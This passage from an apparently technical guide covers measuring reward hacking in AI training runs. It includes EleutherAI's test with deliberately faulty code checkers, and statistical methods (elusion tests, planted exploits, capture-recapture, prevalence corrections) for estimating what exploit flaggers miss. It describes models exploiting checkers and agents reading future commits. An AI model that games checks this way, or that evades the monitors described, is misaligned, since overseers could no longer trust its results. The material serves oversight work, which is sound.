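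Angell and colleagues therefore combined their estimates with an extreme-value forecast. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded queries and reliably predicted the worst case in the other 70%. But the second set was only a little over twice the size of the first, and both came from the same 309 original questions. A random split would put rewordings of nearly every question in both sets, so a new batch of training tasks would be a harder test.

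### EleutherAI's test on coding exploits

EleutherAI tested whether importance sampling could measure reward hacking before it appeared in ordinary samples. The test used about 1,200 programming problems, each with a deliberately faulty checker. One checker skipped all tests if the code contained a certain phrase, and another accepted any solution that came with its own validator approving it. The problem text included a hint that explained the flaw. A separate, secure checker identified which passing solutions were exploits.

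EleutherAI trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b by supervised fine-tuning, which here means training it to imitate examples of exploits. Reinforcement learning would have been more realistic, but fine-tuning allowed more experiments and gave a smoother learning curve, and the team had run into software problems with reinforcement learning. The design called for 14 types of exploit in training and ten others in testing. However, one passage describes training on the 611 test problems, and the published number of passes through the data fits that figure better, so it is unclear how new the test exploits were to the model.

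To get a proposal, EleutherAI fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b, the donor, on the test exploits with no reasoning attached. When the donor then solved the problems with reasoning, it still exploited in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally revealed the intention to exploit. The researchers took the first few words of this reasoning (at least five) and let the model under study continue from there. The weight compares only how likely each model was to write those opening words.

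They compared the estimates with direct sampling, which used 64 attempts per problem at the early checkpoints. The last column follows from the two rates. (The published ratios for checkpoints 6 and 25 are ten times smaller, which doesn't fit the published rates.)

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured exploit rate | Error of the estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 97,000 times too low |
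| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 times too high |

The measured rate at checkpoint 1, 0.029%, is about three times the prevalence in the running example. In a run of a million trajectories, the expected number of exploits would be 290 at the measured rate but 0.003 at the estimated rate. A team that believed the estimate would conclude that the run was almost certainly free of exploits.

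The measured rate is uncertain because it rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. Even the low end of its 95% confidence interval, about 0.002%, is roughly 8,000 times the estimate. The estimates came within a factor of ten of the true rate only from checkpoint 44 onward. At that checkpoint, 6.6% of attempts were exploits, so anyone reading 50 trajectories would very probably have seen one. The weights were still so noisy that three of the later estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

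### Why the early estimates were too low

The donor's opening words led the model towards deliberate exploits, but most exploits early in training seem to have been accidental. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the real exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". It found no such words in the reasoning for three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6 and 35 of the 56 at checkpoint 15. In those cases, the model had reasoned normally and written code that happened to pass the faulty checker.

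By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of 192 exploits lacked these words. In the median case, the first of these words still appeared 41% of the way through the reasoning, long after the opening words that the donor supplied. The proposal had therefore oversampled a rare route and nearly missed the common one, as in the earlier example with accidental and deliberate exploits. The early estimates rested on one to ten exploits with very uneven weights, which explains why the estimate fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the true rate rose.

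Openings from other sources were worse than the related donor's. That donor's first five words led to an exploit 4.1% of the time at checkpoint 1, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model under study was also much less likely to have written the Claude openings itself. Five-word openings from a donor based on a different model, Qwen 3 8B, elicited exploits almost as often as the related donor's, but their wording was the least natural of the three.

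The method may work better for complicated exploits that a model is unlikely to stumble on. For four such types, direct sampling first found exploits at checkpoint 25, where the measured rate was 0.1% and the estimate was 0.08%. These are close, but the estimates for other types were also improving by then. The estimates at the three earlier checkpoints can't be checked, because there were no observed exploits to compare them with.

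### Predicting which exploits will spread

A biased estimate can still show whether exploits are becoming more likely. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints for each type of exploit and used its slope to predict whether the type would ever exceed 10% of attempts. Six of the 16 cases did. With two checkpoints the slopes had an AUROC of 0.90, and with three they separated the cases perfectly. Slopes based on the unrelated donor reached 0.82 with three checkpoints, and those based on Claude's openings reached 0.52, about the same as guessing.

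EleutherAI warns that this task was probably too easy. Eight of the ten cases that stayed below 10% came from models trained on ordinary or unrelated data, so the slopes were mainly used to distinguish a model that was learning to exploit from models that were not. Only two came from the model trained on exploits, which is too few to support a conclusion. In a real run, all the exploit types would develop in the same model on the same kind of data, and some would not be monitored by anyone.

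The published comparison also omits an obvious alternative, which is to track the trend in direct samples. The measured rate rose tenfold between the first two checkpoints, from 0.029% to 0.3%, so a program that could recognise the exploits might have given the same warning from about 10,000 attempts at each checkpoint. Importance sampling needed far fewer attempts per problem, so it could still be worthwhile where trajectories are expensive.

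### Rarer events and longer trajectories

Later work has improved the proposal, though on much simpler events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* changes the model's weights in small steps to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior. It needs a signal that rises as the event gets closer, but no examples of the event. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates on a small model were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

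Most of these events consisted of a particular word or word fragment appearing in a text of at most 50 tokens. The researchers chose these events because they could calculate the true probabilities. An agent may write 100,000 tokens in one trajectory, and the weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the altered model made each token only 0.1% more likely, the weight would be about 10⁻⁴³. Weighting only the opening words, as EleutherAI did, avoids this problem but leaves the altered model little influence over what happens later.

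In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one. They pause at intervals and use more of the sampling budget on unfinished texts that seem likely to end in the event, based on the model's internal activity. This could suit exploits that begin with ordinary work, because the search can change direction partway through. They tested the method on safety-related tasks, but its value for long agent trajectories has not yet been shown.

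All these versions of importance sampling require a definition of the event, and EleutherAI's donor also required finished examples of the exploits. A team could use such a donor to produce more examples of a known exploit for testing its reviewers and flaggers, even if the estimated rate is wrong. The donor would be much less likely to produce a kind of exploit absent from its training data.

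## Measuring what the flagger missed

The number of exploits a team finds depends on both how many there were and how well the team searched. If a team screens a million trajectories and confirms 80 exploits, the run could contain 100 or several thousand. A count of zero can be just as uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared human review of a food-ordering chatbot with the automated check meant to catch its failures. In the same 100 conversations, the check reported no failures and people confirmed 23 distinct defects. Meerkat found 16 cases of cheating on CyBench, where CAISI had reported four. The earlier search may also have missed some, although the two searches covered different runs.

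A team can estimate how many exploits its flagger missed by reading part of the unflagged set, planting exploits, comparing two detectors, or correcting the flag rate for the flagger's known errors. Reading the unflagged set should come first because it requires the fewest assumptions about what the missed exploits look like.

### Elusion tests

Lawyers have a similar problem when a court orders a company to hand over every relevant email. They search a large collection with keywords or a classifier, and then check what the search left behind. The null set consists of the documents that the search did not return and those that reviewers judged irrelevant. In an elusion test, people read a random sample of the null set to estimate how much of it is relevant. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines this share, in the terms used here, as

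elusion = missed / (missed + correctly left out)

In a patent dispute with the company O2COOL, Deal Genius read 2,397 of about 590,000 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Philip Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence, applied this rate to the null set, which had since grown to 662,502 documents. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023), he estimated that the search had missed about 530 relevant documents. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 70 to 2,000 missed documents.

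A new search for two people's names then found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro therefore questioned the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search. But the 28 documents were consistent with a properly conducted test, because a random sample of 2,397 would miss all of them about 89% of the time, and 28 is far fewer than the estimated 530. A targeted search can easily find a small group of documents that a small random sample is likely to miss.

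Suppose a flagger with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% has screened the million trajectories in the running example. It leaves 949,925 unflagged, 20 of which contain the exploit. A reviewer who reads 500 of these at random has a 1% chance of finding the exploit. If all 500 are clean, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the exploit's rate among unflagged trajectories at 0.6%, or about 5,700 trajectories.

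Without a flagger, 500 clean reads from the whole run would give an upper limit of about 6,000 exploits, so screening has barely lowered the limit. To show that fewer than 100 exploits remain in the unflagged set, reviewers would need about 28,000 clean reads, compared with 29,500 for the same claim about the whole run without screening. The flagger cuts the reading needed to find an exploit by a factor of 16, but it cuts the reading needed to rule out a given number of them by only about 5%. This is because it removes only 5% of the trajectories, and reviewers must sample the rest as densely as before.

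The sample sizes and benchmarks that lawyers use are too lenient for this purpose. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Favro mentions 2% as a benchmark below which the parties may agree to stop searching. In the running example, 2% of the unflagged set is about 19,000 trajectories.

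A low elusion rate is also weak evidence that the flagger works well. A flagger that marked nothing would have an elusion rate of 0.01% here, because exploits are that rare. If people confirm 80 exploits among the flags and find none in 500 unflagged trajectories, the flagger could have missed anywhere from zero to 5,700 exploits, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 1.4% to 100%.

The team should also check the trajectories that people read and dismissed. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that testing only the null set can overestimate sensitivity, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. In the running example, if readers with a sensitivity of 70% reviewed every flagged trajectory, they would dismiss 24 of the 80 exploits among them, more than the 20 that the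 flagger missed.

### Planted exploits

A team can measure the flagger's sensitivity directly by adding known exploits. It could insert exploit commands into copies of ordinary trajectories, as Li and colleagues did for HackBench, and mix the copies into the run before screening. It should keep a hidden list of the copies so it can remove them from the results and from any training data.

If the flagger marks 40 of 50 planted exploits, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67–89%. Suppose people also confirm 80 real exploits among the flags. Dividing 80 by the sensitivity gives an estimate of 100 real exploits in the run, including 20 that the flagger missed. Across the confidence interval, the estimated number missed ranges from 10 to 39. If the flagger instead marked 160 of 200 planted exploits, the sensitivity interval would narrow to 74–85%.

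This estimate is far more precise than the elusion test's limit of 5,700, but it applies only to the types of exploit the team planted. Suppose 40 of the planted exploits edit the tests and ten copy a fix from later commits. A flagger that catches every edit and none of the copied fixes also scores 80%, but it will find no real exploits if they are all copied fixes. Teams should therefore report the result for each type, although catching none of ten examples shows only that the sensitivity for that type is below about 26%, at 95% confidence.

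Ready-made tests have a similar limitation. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) measures how often LLM judges miss misbehaviour and how often they raise false alarms. Its categories include specification gaming, which includes reward exploits. A judge's score there may not hold for a team's own tasks. CAISI stores the labels from its human reviews so it can reuse them to validate its tools. Such labels come from real transcripts but cover only exploits that somebody has already found.

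Planted exploits should go through the whole process, including human review. If the flagger marks 80% of them and readers recognise 70% of those, the process finds 56%. A full test can also reveal faults unrelated to detection. In the chatbot study, a language model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. None of the notes had any effect, because the check that could block a release responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. A few planted defects would probably have revealed that the notes could not block a release.

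### Two detectors and their overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for two detectors that search the same trajectories. If they find n₁ and n₂ exploits, and m of these are the same, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose detector A finds 60 exploits and detector B finds 40, including 24 (40%) of the 60 that A found. If B is equally good at finding the exploits A missed, its 40 finds are 40% of the total, so the total is 100. Together they found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76, which leaves 24 that both missed. The usual formula for the error gives a 95% interval of about 81 to 118 for the total, or between 5 and 42 missed by both.

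The calculation assumes that A's chance of finding an exploit doesn't depend on whether B finds it. In practice, some exploits are easier for both to find. Suppose that 50 of the 100 exploits are obvious, and A finds 90% of these and B finds 70%. The other 50 are subtle, and A finds 30% and B finds 10%. A still finds 60 and B still finds 40, but the expected overlap rises to 33. The estimated total falls to 73, which implies that both missed only about six exploits, when the true number is 33. Exploits that neither detector can recognise don't affect the counts, so the estimate would be the same however many of them the run contained.

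Two readers can serve as detectors too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One reported 15 with defects and the other nine, with eight in common, which gives an estimate of 17 defective conversations in total. One of the reports was apparently a false alarm, and removing it lowers the estimate to 15 or 16. The two people found 15 real cases between them, which suggests that they missed at most one. That is probably too optimistic, because both worked from the same transcripts and written definitions, and the formula doesn't account for blind spots they shared.

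It is better to use detectors that rely on different evidence, such as a judge that reads the transcript and a program that examines file access on the host machine. With more than two detectors, a team can estimate the number of unseen exploits using Chao's estimator, which is about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of exploits found by exactly one detector and f₂ the number found by exactly two. If 20 exploits were found by one detector and 10 by two, the estimate is 20 unseen. The estimator allows for some exploits being harder to find than others, and statisticians usually treat its result as a lower limit for that reason. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) used such estimates to decide when reviewers could stop searching for documents. In simulations, a cautious version found about the same share of relevant documents as earlier methods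 and saved more work.

People have to confirm which flagged trajectories contain exploits before applying these formulas. In the running example, two independent flaggers with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would each mark 50,075 trajectories and agree on about 2,560. The Lincoln–Petersen formula would give an estimate of 980,000 exploits from these unconfirmed flags. The method is therefore more practical for a small evaluation, where people can review every flagged trajectory.

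### Correcting the flag rate

The Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, estimates prevalence without confirming individual flags. If a is the share of trajectories that the flagger marks, s its sensitivity and f its false positive rate, then a = ps + (1 − p)f. Solving for the prevalence p gives

p = (a − f)/(s − f)

In the running example, the flagger marks 5.0075% of trajectories, so p is 0.0075%/75%, or 0.01%, which is correct. But the estimate is accurate only if the team knows the false positive rate almost exactly. If the team assumes 5%, the formula gives about 1,400 exploits instead of 100 when the true rate on this run is 5.1%, and about minus 1,200 when it is 4.9%.

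The problem arises whenever exploits are much rarer than false alarms, because the formula then subtracts two large and nearly equal numbers. To estimate the prevalence here to within half its value, the team would have to measure the false positive rate to within about 0.004 percentage points, which would take about 130 million clean trajectories.

A negative estimate is usually reported as zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. It reports zero when the program's rate of positive results falls below its measured false positive rate of 3.2%. That rate comes from three errors among 94 pairs of comments, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 9%. A zero produced this way means only that the flags can't be distinguished from false alarms. For the 100 chatbot conversations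 in which the check reported no failures, the formula could not recover any of the 23 defects either.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against reusing a judge's error rates from one model on another. On biology questions, one judge's value of s − f, the formula's denominator, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Sharing error rates between models led to a comparison that favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A training run carries the same risk, since the agent's style changes between checkpoints and the judge's error rates may change with it.

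*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical approach, which Pinterest uses to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Pinterest designs its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives, the larger source of error when violations are rare, and measures the remaining errors on random samples of the same data. It normally applies the correction only once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the running example, the false positive rate is almost all of the flag rate, so the correction can't give a useful estimate. If people confirm every flag first, f is close to zero and the formula becomes the number found divided by the sensitivity, as with planted exploits.

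### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a program's verdict on every trajectory with human labels for a random few. In its basic form, with flags and labels recorded as 1 or 0,

estimate = share flagged − average of (flag − human label) in the sample

The average measures how much the flagger overcounts, so the team doesn't need separate estimates of the flagger's sensitivity and false positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples.

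The estimate is still poor in the running example. In a random sample of 500 trajectories, the flagger would raise about 25 false alarms, and chance variation in that number gives the estimate a typical error of about one percentage point, which is 100 times the prevalence. Ignoring the flagger and counting the exploits in the same 500 trajectories gives a typical error of about 0.045 percentage points, 22 times smaller.

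A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the flagger's contribution by a number λ, chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. Here the best λ is about 0.0016, so the flagger barely affects the estimate. For rare exploits, PPI++ reduces the variance by a fraction roughly equal to the flagger's sensitivity times its precision, which is about 0.1% here. If the flagger marked the same 80 exploits but only 420 clean trajectories, the reduction would be about 13%.

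Newer methods let a model choose which items people should label. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them. One of its datasets had 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions (about 3,560), the 95% intervals from the three model-guided methods contained the true fraud rate only 63 to 82% of the time. The intervals from plain random sampling, and from prediction-powered inference with randomly chosen transactions labeled, contained it 92% of the time.

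Wu and colleagues suspect that the failures came from fraud to which the model gave a low probability. It gave 39 of the 223 fraudulent transactions a fraud probability below 1%, so the methods were less likely to select them for labelling. A sample that contains none of these gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. The running example has a sixteenth of that prevalence and a seventh of the labels, so a team should not rely on such intervals there. The zero-find bound from a random sample is wide but remains valid.

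### Dividing 500 reads

A team that can read 500 trajectories has to decide how many to take from the flagger's list and how many to sample at random from all the others, including flagged trajectories it didn't take from the list. The next table uses the flagger with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. The figures assume that readers notice every exploit and that exploits are no more common at the top of the list than in the rest of it, since many trajectories may share the highest score.

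| Reads from the flag list | Random reads from the rest | Chance of at least one find | Upper limit for the rest if all its reads are clean |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 0 | 55% | none |
| 400 | 100 | 48% | 29,500 |
| 250 | 250 | 35% | 11,900 |
| 100 | 400 | 18% | 7,500 |
| 0 | 500 | 4.9% | 6,000 |

A team that mainly wants to find an exploit so that it can repair the task should spend most of its reads on the flag list and keep perhaps 100 for the random sample. Setting those 100 aside lowers the chance of a find by only seven percentage points, and they may reveal a common exploit that the flagger can't recognise. A team that has to state a limit should spend most of its reads on the random sample. Reading 100 trajectories from the flag list and 400 at random is a reasonable split, because moving those 100 reads out of the random sample raises the limit by only a quarter and makes a find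 almost four times as likely.

A better flagger makes it easier to divide reads between flagged trajectories and the random sample. If it flags only 500 trajectories, 80 of them with exploits, reading 100 of the flagged trajectories finds 16 exploits on average and leaves 400 reads for the random sample. Filtering trajectories before drawing that sample can also lower the upper limit on missed exploits. If a fifth of trajectories pass the filter, including every exploit, drawing all 400 random reads from that fifth lowers the limit from 7,500 to about 1,500.

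A team can also draw one sample instead of two, giving riskier trajectories a higher chance of selection and weighting each trajectory reviewed by the inverse of its chance. Pinterest does this for its daily measurements and gives every item at least a minimum chance of selection. For the same number of labels, Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations this way as by sampling on number of views alone.

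Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues with samples of 10,000 items, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval almost three times as wide as using the score itself, because violations with low scores were rarely selected but had very large weights when they were. With 500 reads and very rare exploits, two separate samples are easier to interpret.

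### What a review report should state

"We reviewed 500 trajectories and found one exploit" could describe a careful random sample or 500 trajectories picked because they looked interesting. The following example uses invented figures to show the details an outsider needs to work out what the result rules out.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | All 1,000,000 trajectories from steps 1 to 100, not counting attempts that the training system discarded |
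| Sampling rule | The 100 trajectories with the highest flag scores, and 400 chosen at random from the other 999,900 |
| Reads | 500 whole trajectories, with one reader each |
| Sensitivity | The flagger marked 40 of 50 planted exploits, and readers noticed 35 of 50 (70%); both tests used edited tests and copied fixes |
| Finds | One exploit among the 100, none among the 400 |
| Bound | At most 10,700 of the other 999,900 trajectories contain an exploit, at 95% confidence, if readers notice 70% |

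The bound comes only from the 400 random reads. It would be 7,500 if readers noticed every exploit, and dividing by their sensitivity of 70% raises it to 10,700. The 95% interval for that sensitivity is about 56% to 81%, and at the lower end the bound would be 13,300. The bound doesn't cover exploits that readers are less likely to notice than the planted ones. The calculation doesn't use the flagger's sensitivity, but that figure helps an outsider judge how many exploits like the planted ones the flags would have caught.

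The team should also record the versions of the flagger's model and instructions, since changing either can alter its error rates. Pinterest saves these for each daily run, along with the sampled items, their weights and the labels. CAISI encourages evaluators to describe their review methods and to share transcripts, or at least a representative part of them. SWE-bench publishes the logs of its leaderboard entries. This meant that after someone discovered that agents could read future commits, outsiders could check old runs to assess how much the loophole had affected the scores.
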